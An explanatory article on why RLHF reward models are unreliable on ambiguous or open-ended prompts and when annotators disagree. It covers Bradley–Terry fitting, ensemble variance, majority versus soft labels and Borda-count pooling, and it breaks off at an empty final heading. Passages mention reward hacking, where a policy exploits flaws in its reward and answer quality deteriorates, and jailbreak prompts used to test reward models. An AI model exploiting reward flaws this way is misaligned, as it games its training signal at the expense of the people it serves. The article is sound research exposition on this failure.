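# Reward model unreliability on ambiguous prompts and overfitting to evaluator noise in preference optimisation

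## From human comparisons to a reward, and where error enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements about their answers. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one, as with a summary or a piece of advice. Annotators compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. These scores are estimates that are more accurate for some prompts than for others, and training moves the language model towards high-scoring answers whether or not the scores are right.

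Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Supervised examples teach the model the question-and-answer format. Preference training, where RLHF is the main method, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers tasks such as mathematics, where developers can check the result. Preference training has no answer key, so a wrong score can easily go unnoticed.

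### From a preference pair to a trained policy

In an example from Lambert, a user asks how to sleep better. One answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other sets out a goal, some steps for tonight and a list of daily habits. An annotator reads both and marks one as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out what became the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Working at OpenAI, they hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's own outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward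 model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No human labelled anything in this step, so everything the language model learned there about good answers came from the reward model. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

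The link between a choice and a number is the Bradley–Terry model. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

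Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to its label. Suppose the current scores put A ahead of B by 1. The penalty is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B, and a label favouring B has about 2.7 times as much influence on the scores. This greater influence helps correct the model when its scores are wrong, but it is just as great when the label is wrong.

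The formula also implies that annotators will often disagree. If two annotators independently judge a pair with a reward gap of 1, they pick the same answer only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Disagreement between annotators therefore doesn't by itself show that the Bradley–Terry model has failed.

In the reinforcement learning step the language model goes by the name of the policy: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training raises the policy's expected reward under a constraint, which Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, write as follows:

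maximise the average reward of the policy's answers, subject to KL(policy ‖ reference policy) ≤ δ

The reference policy is the model before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and δ is the distance that the developers allow. They limit this distance because the further the policy moves, the more room it has to exploit mistakes in the reward model, and because it may also lose abilities that the reward does not measure. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the standard ways of measuring the distance do not use the reward model, so a change of a given size counts the same towards the limit whether the reward behind it is reliable or close to a guess.

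Two variants of the recipe are now common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt and makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average. The reward may come from a fitted reward model or from another language model acting as judge. Here, "evaluator" means any source of judgement in training, including human annotators.

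### Splitting a reward into value and error

Write the reward of an answer as

r = f + e

where f is the true value of the answer and e is the reward error. Nobody observes f directly, but an experimenter can hold it still and watch what the reward does. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, did this with language models that judged travel plans for groups of people. They took 60 plans and produced 55 versions of each, changing the order, the formatting or the wording while leaving the itinerary and its quality alone. All versions of a plan should get one score, so the spread that remains is error. For medium and good plans that had to satisfy eight people, rewording produced about 2.6 times as much variance as asking the judges to score the unchanged text again. The estimate rests on the assumption that the rewrites really did leave quality untouched, which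 is plausible for a reordered list and less certain for a paraphrase.

How much damage an error does depends on how different the answers are to begin with. The signal share expresses this for the answers to one prompt:

signal share = Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(e))

The signal share is the fraction of the variance in rewards that comes from true differences in quality. Psychologists have long used this fraction to describe the reliability of a test. Zheng and colleagues use the signal-to-noise ratio, Var(f) / Var(e), which carries the same information. A signal-to-noise ratio of 1 corresponds to a signal share of one half.

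If two of a prompt's four answers have a true value of 5 and the other two have a true value of 1, the variance of the true values is 4. With a reward error variance of 1, the signal share is 4/5, or 0.8. If another prompt has two answers worth 3.5 and two worth 2.5, the variance of the true values is 0.25, and the same error variance gives a signal share of only 0.2. Zheng and colleagues derive a formula, for independent, normally distributed errors, that converts the signal share into the probability that the reward puts an answer on the correct side of its group's average. This probability is 99% for the first prompt and 72% for the second, compared with 50% for random guessing.

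When a score is split into a true value f and an error e, their variances add only if the two are uncorrelated. An error shared by all answers to a prompt does no harm, because it cancels when those answers are compared. A consistent bias towards some answers, such as a reward model adding a point to every long answer, is worse, and scoring the same text repeatedly will not reveal it. The split also assumes that each answer has one true value, which is doubtful when people want different things.

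### Four things called variance

Researchers in this field use "variance" or "uncertainty" for at least four different quantities, and a method that reduces one may leave the others unchanged.

Annotators can disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" with a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer. If three out of five annotators choose the longer one, the label records a 60% majority. This disagreement between people exists before anyone has trained a reward model.

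Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely differing scores to a single short answer about who created Superman. The disagreement within such a set of models, called an ensemble, serves as a measure of uncertainty. The measure is incomplete because a mistake that all ten models learned from their shared data does not make them disagree.

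One reward model's scores can also vary across the answers to a single prompt. GRPO works with this variation, which combines real differences between answers with evaluator error. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows this in the variance of rewards of 0 or 1 that are sometimes flipped. If every sampled answer to a prompt is correct but the evaluator wrongly fails one in ten, the rewards still have a variance of 0.09, and training will treat the wrongly failed answers as worse.

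Finally, a reward model can be more accurate on some kinds of prompt than on others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one right answer from four, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The model with the highest average score picked correctly in 98.4% of cases where the wrong answers strayed from the question, but in 66.3% of cases where the right answer had to follow a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

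In r = f + e, the spread of rewards over the answers to one prompt is the variance of r, which reflects both f and e. Disagreement within an ensemble estimates part of e. Disagreement among annotators affects the labels the reward model learned from, and it may mean that f differs from person to person. Accuracy is uneven across kinds of prompt when the signal share is high for some and low for others.

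### Unclear prompts, open prompts and divided annotators

Two kinds of prompt are particularly hard for evaluators. An underspecified prompt can reasonably be read in more than one way. For example, Zhang and colleagues found the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" in a public dataset (PostgreSQL is database software). One answer was written as a robust and scalable server introducing itself, and the other was a command prompt waiting for input. Which is better depends on what the user meant. An open-ended prompt has a clear meaning but many good answers. Malik and colleagues give the example "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven equally good answers.

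The true value f of an answer to the underspecified prompt depends on how the prompt is read, and asking the user could settle which reading is right. The open-ended prompt needs no clarification, and its good answers are nearly equal in value, so Var(f) among them is close to zero and almost any difference in their rewards is error. Open-ended requests are common. The contractors classed 45.6% of the prompts used to train Ouyang and colleagues' reward model as generation, which includes requests for stories, and another 11.2% as brainstorming.

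Annotators can disagree because somebody has made a mistake or because they want different things. One prompt in the data of Zhang and colleagues asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain mathematical group, and one answer proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. An annotator who prefers that answer for its confident tone has made a mistake that a mathematician could correct, but an annotator who likes a 53-word answer about necklaces has made no mistake for an expert to correct. Disagreement that comes from different tastes or different readings is called diverging preferences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it accounts for most of the disagreement in the two datasets they studied.

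Researchers knew early on that their labels were contestable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that pairs of similar outputs have no clear right answer, and that labellers disagreed a good deal even when they shared an understanding of the task and tried to be consistent. On summaries, the researchers chose the same output as their hired labellers 46% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Ouyang and colleagues left open how their models behave on inputs where people disagree about the desired behaviour.

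The standard reward model cannot distinguish mistakes from diverging preferences. Suppose annotators split evenly on two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are equally good and everybody picks at random. In the second, half of the annotators strongly want brevity and the other half strongly want detail. The Bradley–Terry formula fits both pairs best with a reward gap of zero, which describes the first pair fairly but doesn't match any annotator's preference in the second.

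### What more data would remove

Collecting more labels for each comparison removes some of the uncertainty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that single labellers agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and that the majority vote of three labellers agreed with them on 77%. Part of the disagreement was therefore individual error that voting removed. The remaining 23% could be more individual error or a real difference in judgement between the researchers and the labellers. Agreement rates alone are not enough to determine which.

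*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, gives the standard way of separating the two. Consider all the reward models that are plausible given the data, each of which predicts a probability that an annotator will prefer A. The total variance of the label is then a sum:

total variance = variance of the predicted probability across models + average of the label variance within each model

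The first term is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness that would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose one plausible model predicts a 90% chance that A is preferred and another predicts 10%. The average is 50%, and the total variance of 0.25 divides into 0.16 epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. If both models instead predict 50%, the total is still 0.25, but all of it is aleatoric. The average prediction is the same in both cases, so it can't show that collecting more labels is useful only in the first.

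*RewardUQ* makes the usual Bradley–Terry assumption that the reward is a fixed number and that all randomness comes from the annotator's choice. This assumption fits poorly when annotators' preferences diverge. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated human ratings often form polarised clusters. More ratings would define these clusters more clearly but would not merge them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore computes separate numbers for the disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates and the disagreement among human raters.

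"Irremovable" here means not removable by collecting more data of the same kind. A model could predict much of the remaining disagreement if developers knew which annotator wanted brevity, or if the user explained what sort of database pretence they wanted.

### Three claims open to test

Reward models are more reliable on some prompts than on others. If they were about equally reliable on all prompts, developers could measure the error once and apply a single correction to the whole dataset.

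Noisy labels distort training. This is not obvious, because random errors might cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs. Evidence of the distortion has to show that the policy got worse, and a reward model's poor benchmark score is not enough.

Treating all prompts as equally reliable amplifies error. In the example with four answers to each prompt, the rewards had a signal share of 0.8 for one prompt and 0.2 for the other. If an algorithm rescales both sets of rewards to the same size, as GRPO does in its usual form, the second prompt affects the policy about as much as the first, though far more of its effect comes from error.

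## Ten reward models trained on the same data

If reward models were equally reliable on every prompt, models trained in the same way should disagree by about the same amount on each one. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much the ten reward models that scored the Superman answer so differently disagreed on examples from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this benchmark, which pairs each prompt with an accepted and a rejected answer and sorts the prompts into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

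Banerjee and colleagues computed two variances across the ten models for each pair of answers. The score variance is the variance of the accepted answer's score. The gap variance is the variance of the accepted answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Section of RewardBench | Mean score variance | Mean gap variance | Median score variance | Median gap variance |
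|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The score variance is large and fairly even, at around 4 or somewhat higher in all four sections. A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap variance is smaller and very uneven, with a mean about 26 times as high for chat as for reasoning. Chat has the lowest score variance and the highest gap variance, so the models appear to agree most on chat prompts by the first measure and least by the second.

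The models' disagreement also varies a lot within each section. In hard chat, the mean gap variance is more than three times the median, which happens when the models roughly agree on most pairs and disagree strongly on a minority.

### Why a constant offset changes nothing

The Bradley–Terry model predicts which of two answers annotators will prefer using only the difference between the answers' rewards. A reward model that gives two answers 12 and 9 therefore makes the same prediction as one that gives them 15 and 12, although the two reward models differ by three points on each answer.

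The policy also learns the same thing from either model. Its probabilities for the answers to one prompt always add up to 1, so adding a constant c to all of their rewards adds exactly c to the average reward:

Σ π(y) (r(y) + c) = Σ π(y) r(y) + c

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y. The constant c adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward, so the best policy stays the same. Banerjee and colleagues show that this holds even if every prompt has a different constant, because training can only move probability between answers to the same prompt. Only the gap variance matters for training, because it excludes these constants, while the score variance includes them.

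However, the prompt's offset does affect individual updates when an algorithm draws only one answer per prompt, because there is no second answer to compare it with. The effect averages out over many updates, but it adds noise to them.

A standard identity shows how much of the score variance comes from offsets:

gap variance = Var(accepted) + Var(rejected) − 2 Cov(accepted, rejected)

The measured gap variance is 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning. If the ten models made unrelated errors on the two answers, the covariance would be zero and the gap variance would be about twice the score variance, or 8.4 and 9.4. The two scores in a pair therefore rise and fall together across the models, with a correlation of roughly 0.72 for chat and 0.99 for reasoning, assuming that scores for rejected answers vary as much as scores for accepted ones. Even if that assumption is only roughly true, most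 of the models' disagreement about a single answer is an offset that each model adds to both scores, which cancels when the two answers are compared.

### Ten heads on one backbone

The ten reward models share one language model and differ only in their scoring heads. Banerjee and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, as an ordinary reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs from several public datasets. They then froze the language model, added nine more scoring heads beside the original one, and trained only the heads for another half pass through the data. Training the heads took 7 hours, compared with 51 hours for the first stage.

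A head is a list of 2,048 weights. The frozen language model, or backbone, turns a prompt and an answer into 2,048 numbers, and the head multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈z₂₀₄₈

All ten heads take the same numbers z from the backbone and differ only in their weights w. The variance between their scores can therefore show how much uncertainty remains after training about how to turn z into a score, but not whether z itself is wrong. If z doesn't reflect a false date in an answer, none of the heads can correct for it, and the variance can be close to zero while the score is badly wrong.

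The heads were also trained on the same pairs in the same batches, so neither the choice of data nor its order can explain their differences. Fitting one linear head to a frozen backbone is a logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution that all ten heads would approach with enough training. The nine added heads must therefore have started from different weights, and half a pass through the data was too short for them to converge. Longer training would probably have made the variances smaller, so their absolute size means little.

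Comparisons between kinds of prompt are more informative. Training brings the heads into closer agreement on features that often distinguish accepted from rejected answers in the data than on features that rarely do. A high gap variance may therefore indicate that the two answers in a pair differ in an unfamiliar way. To capture more of the possible error, researchers would need models that differ in more than their heads, for example in their pretraining.

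### Is open chat where reward models are least sure?

The gap variances suggest that the signal share is low for open-ended prompts because the reward error is large. Chat prompts tend to have many good answers, while mathematics and code have right and wrong ones, so reward scores would be most uncertain for open-ended prompts.

Hard chat doesn't fit this explanation well. It also consists of instructions to a chatbot, but its mean gap variance is only a third of that for chat, and its median is about a sixth. The comparison is imperfect because hard chat includes trick questions that are less open than ordinary requests. Still, if openness were the main cause, hard chat should be closer to chat than to reasoning, but its median is much closer to that of reasoning.

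The way Lambert and colleagues built the pairs suggests another explanation. For many of the chat pairs, they took the accepted answer from a strong model and the rejected answer from a weak one. In 100 of the 358 chat pairs, the accepted answer is from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one is from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. Other chat pairs combine an answer rated 10 out of 10 with one rated 1. In hard chat, the rated pairs combine an answer rated 7 or 8 with one rated 5 or 6, and many rejected answers are polished replies to a slightly different question. In reasoning, 984 of the 1,431 pairs combine a correct program with one that has bugs.

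With linear heads, such differences affect the gap variance directly. The gap that a head assigns to a pair is

gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈d₂₀₄₈

where each d is the difference between the backbone's numbers for the two answers. Two programs that differ by one character will usually give very similar numbers. Every d is then small, every head's gap is close to zero, and the ten gaps have little room to differ. If all the differences d were twice as large, each head's gap would double and the gap variance would quadruple, although the heads would agree exactly as well as before on which answer is better. The high variance for chat may simply reflect how different the two answers are.

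Dividing the average gap across the ten models by the gap's standard deviation would show how consistently they prefer the chosen answer. Doubling all the differences d leaves this ratio unchanged. Taking the square roots of the mean variances gives standard deviations of about 1.5 points for chat and 0.3 for reasoning. If the average gap were 6 points for a chat pair and 0.15 for a reasoning pair, the ratios would be 4 and 0.5. With normally distributed gaps, about one model in 30,000 would prefer the rejected chat answer, but 31% would prefer the rejected program. The models would agree far less about the reasoning pair, even though its variance is much smaller.

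These average gaps are invented. Banerjee and colleagues do not report the real averages or how often a head preferred the rejected answer, so the ratio cannot be computed from their results. They conclude that the models' preferences are much more consistent on reasoning. The sizes of the gaps are, but the models may not agree more often on which answer is better.

On the leaderboard that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024, the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3 picked the accepted answer in 99.4% of chat pairs, 86.4% of reasoning pairs and 65.1% of hard chat pairs, where guessing would succeed half the time. Several other models also did best on chat and worst on hard chat. None of them is the ten-head ensemble, but if its heads behave similarly, they disagree most about the size of the gap in the section where the right answer is easiest to pick. This would be expected if the chat gaps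 are large. The signal share for these chat pairs could then be high, because a large Var(f) can outweigh a large Var(e).

The measurements therefore support the claim that reward error is uneven, but they don't show that it is worst for open-ended prompts. The unevenness alone is enough for some purposes. The same authors base a training method on it, RAPO, which gives less weight to rewards with a high estimated variance.

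### Differences from one prompt to the next

Averages over a section of a benchmark can hide differences between individual prompts. In an earlier paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) estimated the uncertainty for each text by asking a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to represent a diverse population and give a lower and an upper bound, between 1 and 100, for how people would judge the text's aesthetic value. The width of these ranges typically differed from the average width by about 14 points. This is weak evidence of uneven reliability, because the instructions asked for a wider range wherever people were likely to disagree, and nobody compared the ranges with the judgements of real people.

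Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, trained a reward model on human comparisons of how helpful an assistant's replies were. For each of ten prompts picked at random from the test data, they sampled 100 answers from the reference policy, scored them and compared each score with its rank among the 100. They call a reward model calibrated if an answer's score equals the share of reference answers it beats, so a score of 0.9 means the answer beats 90% of them. On most of the ten prompts the scores were far from calibrated, and how far depended on the prompt.

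"Calibrated" has a narrow meaning here. The ranks come from the reward model's own scores, so a perfectly calibrated model could still put all the answers in the wrong order. The experiment does show that a score gap of a given size corresponds to different changes in rank on different prompts. If 100 scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an answer that rises from 0.5 to 0.6 overtakes about ten others, but if 80 of the scores lie between 0.5 and 0.6, it overtakes 80. Standard training treats the two cases alike. When a KL penalty of strength β keeps the policy near the reference policy, the best policy multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(gap/β), so a gap of 0.1 has the same effect on every prompt.

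The evidence is thin, since it covers ten prompts and one reward model, and Balashankar and colleagues present it as a scatter plot without a summary statistic. Their remedy replaces each score with the share of reference answers that it beats, estimated from 100 samples per prompt. This puts all prompts on a common scale but keeps the order of the answers, including any mistakes in that order. It also spreads the reference policy's answers evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, if there are few ties. If a reward model's scores for the seven colours of the rainbow differed even slightly, the remedy would stretch those differences across much of the scale, although all seven answers are equally good.

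## Pairs of answers on which annotators disagree

Reward models learn from labels, each of which often combines differing judgements from several annotators. Most public datasets do not show this disagreement, because their makers hired one annotator per pair or published only the combined label. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which consist mainly of requests that real users typed into chatbots.

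MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, who either marked one answer as slightly or significantly better or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who scored the two answers separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, counting a difference of one point as slight and anything larger as significant. They call a pair divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of the pairs are divergent, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

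Excluding slight preferences affects the measured disagreement rate. *Diffusion Reward Models* counts every MultiPref pair with votes on both sides, however weak, and finds disagreement on 45.6% of pairs. The same annotators were fully consistent on 87.1% of examples when they judged only harmlessness, so the task format does not by itself produce split votes.

Zhang and colleagues also report weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones. A value of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are low for data that developers use as a standard of quality.

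### Tastes, readings and mistakes

To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then classified another 50 pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These are the causes that bear most on the choice between taste and error:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
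|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The PostgreSQL prompt is an example of underspecification, and the necklace prompt is an example of verbosity. In the example for format, a user asked how the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu differ, and one answer used a numbered list while the other used headings. In the example for taste, a user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and both answers were nonsense verse. Most of the remaining causes of disagreement concern refusals, such as whether a chatbot should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government.

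Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecification influenced over 75% of the disagreements. The table is consistent with this, since 86% of the MultiPref pairs and 76% of the HelpSteer2 pairs had no recorded error. But the samples contain only 50 to 100 pairs, so a share such as 38% has a sampling error of five to seven percentage points. A more serious problem is that reading a pair can show that one answer is longer, but not that any annotator voted as they did because of its length.

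Asking the same annotators twice would be a more direct test. If they have settled tastes, they will repeat their choices, and if they are guessing, they often won't. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves an identity that turns this idea into a measurement. Let p be the probability that a particular annotator chooses answer A. Then

disagreement between two annotators − disagreement of one annotator with themselves = 2 Var(p)

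where the variance is taken across annotators. If everybody tosses a coin, two annotators disagree 50% of the time, and so do two judgements by one annotator, which makes the difference zero. If half of the annotators always choose A and the other half always choose B, two annotators still disagree 50% of the time, but nobody ever disagrees with themselves. The difference is then 0.5, and all of the disagreement is lasting.

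Zhang and colleagues had only one judgement per annotator for each pair, so they could not measure whether annotators would repeat their choices. Evidence from other data suggests that people are less consistent than the taxonomy implies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 cases. *Diffusion Reward Models* cites a figure of about 63% for agreement between different annotators on a well-known Anthropic dataset. The tasks differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but people can evidently disagree with their own earlier judgements nearly as often as they disagree with other people.

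Removing careless annotators would not fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme, relative to random answering. Most annotators were more consistent than random, and their inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators.

Two facts support Zhang and colleagues. In the repeated comparisons, slight preferences were the unstable ones, and they left out pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference. In their test data, 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs had annotators on both sides who found their preferred answer significantly better, which carelessness would rarely produce. Lasting differences in taste are therefore common, but 75% is a rough figure.

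### A vote of three to one

Suppose three of four annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Developers can train on all four labels, or take a majority vote and train on a single label for A.

Write g for the reward gap r_A − r_B and σ for the logistic function. With all four labels, the average penalty for this pair is

−0.75 log σ(g) − 0.25 log(1 − σ(g))

It is smallest where σ(g) = 0.75, which means g = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. A larger gap would fit three of the labels better, but it would fit the fourth so much worse that the average penalty would rise. With the majority label, the penalty is

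−log σ(g)

With the majority label, the loss is 0.29 at a gap of 1.1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and because the reward model has to fit other pairs with the same weights. But training on the majority label always pushes the gap upwards, just as it would if all four annotators had chosen A.

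A majority among four annotators is also weak evidence of a majority among users. If users are evenly divided, four annotators picked at random will split three to one half of the time and agree unanimously one time in eight. A majority vote therefore produces a winner in five cases out of eight, although neither answer is more popular. Methods that correct for randomly flipped labels would treat the dissenting vote in a three-to-one split as a random error, which is a mistake if that annotator wanted a shorter answer.

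*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares training on majority labels with training on soft labels, which give the share of annotators who prefer an answer. Training on soft labels is equivalent to training on every vote. Soft labels produced smaller reward gaps than majority labels, as the calculation predicts. The effect on accuracy was mixed. After training on MultiPref, a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the accepted answer on RewardBench 71.7% of the time with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it scored 59.3% with soft labels and 57.1% with majority labels.

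Majority labels did more damage to the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On PPE-P, the model with soft labels scored 0.236 and the model with majority labels scored 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always predicting 50%. Fang and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models and checked the answers with a stronger reward model. Answer quality soon deteriorated under the reward model with majority labels, which they attribute to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward.

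### How reward models score divided pairs

Soft labels give the right target for a pair in the training data, but a reward model also has to score new answers that nobody has voted on, so it must predict from the text alone whether people would disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. For each test pair, they recorded the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer it scored higher. This probability is never below 0.5, and it should be lower where people disagree.

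| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

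On MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident on diverging pairs as on pairs with high agreement. Training on all labels made them less confident on all pairs, not on the diverging pairs in particular. On HelpSteer2, the diverging pairs got lower probabilities, but only by 0.03 to 0.04.

On MultiPref, the models were most confident where annotators were most sharply divided. This is likely because people hold strong opposing views about answers that differ visibly, such as a long one and a short one, and large differences between answers tend to produce large reward gaps. Answers that tie are usually more alike, and the models gave ties lower probabilities. A small reward gap can therefore indicate that two answers are similar, but it is a poor indicator of whether people would agree on them.

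Zhang and colleagues summarise this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method for spotting diverging pairs ranks a random diverging pair as more suspicious than a random high-agreement pair. For reward models that give a single score, a smaller reward gap counts as more suspicious. For example, if two diverging pairs have gaps of 0.4 and 1.5, and two high-agreement pairs have gaps of 1.0 and 2.0, the method ranks three of the four possible comparisons correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. It gets only the comparison between 1.5 and 1.0 wrong, because the high-agreement pair has the smaller gap. The single-score models reached between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They included two strong public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

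Language models acting as judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues gave one the instructions from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, which allow ties. It named a winner in 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and in 73.1% of those with high agreement. It could recognise ties to some extent, since it named a winner in only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often in diverging pairs (57.3%) than in high-agreement pairs (64.6%).

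### Pooled votes and the Borda count

A reward model that can't represent disagreement must still combine annotators' votes into its scores, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how it does so in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer wins a comparison with another answer. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

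The Borda count can rank one answer above another that most annotators prefer. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and that 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. Answer B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 0.7. Answer C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, which averages 0.2. The fitted reward is therefore highest for B, although most annotators prefer A. B's reward is about 0.3 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, when 60% do.

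The result also depends on which answers the developers collected. Without answer C, the same annotators' preferences would have given A a higher reward than B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely rank B last, A wins with a Borda count of 0.6, against 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B.

Votes also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and gain 1 point if the chatbot leaves the grant out, while the other 20% gain 10 points if it mentions it. Mentioning the grant is worth 2 points per user on average, and leaving it out is worth 0.8. But 80% of the votes favour leaving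 it out, so the fitted reward for leaving it out is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer somebody prefers but not by how much. They also show that the fitted reward does rank answers by average benefit if people's deviations from the average value are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Ordinary noise can meet these conditions, but two groups with opposite tastes violate independence, because whether an annotator likes the long answer predicts whether they will like the short one.

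Siththaranjan and colleagues found the effect of pooling in real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half of the labels record which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves. However, the pooled model was 68.2% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 49.5% for the harmlessness model. The developers' two aims therefore conflicted, and pooling the labels set the trade-off between them without anyone choosing it.

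### Predicting a spread of opinion

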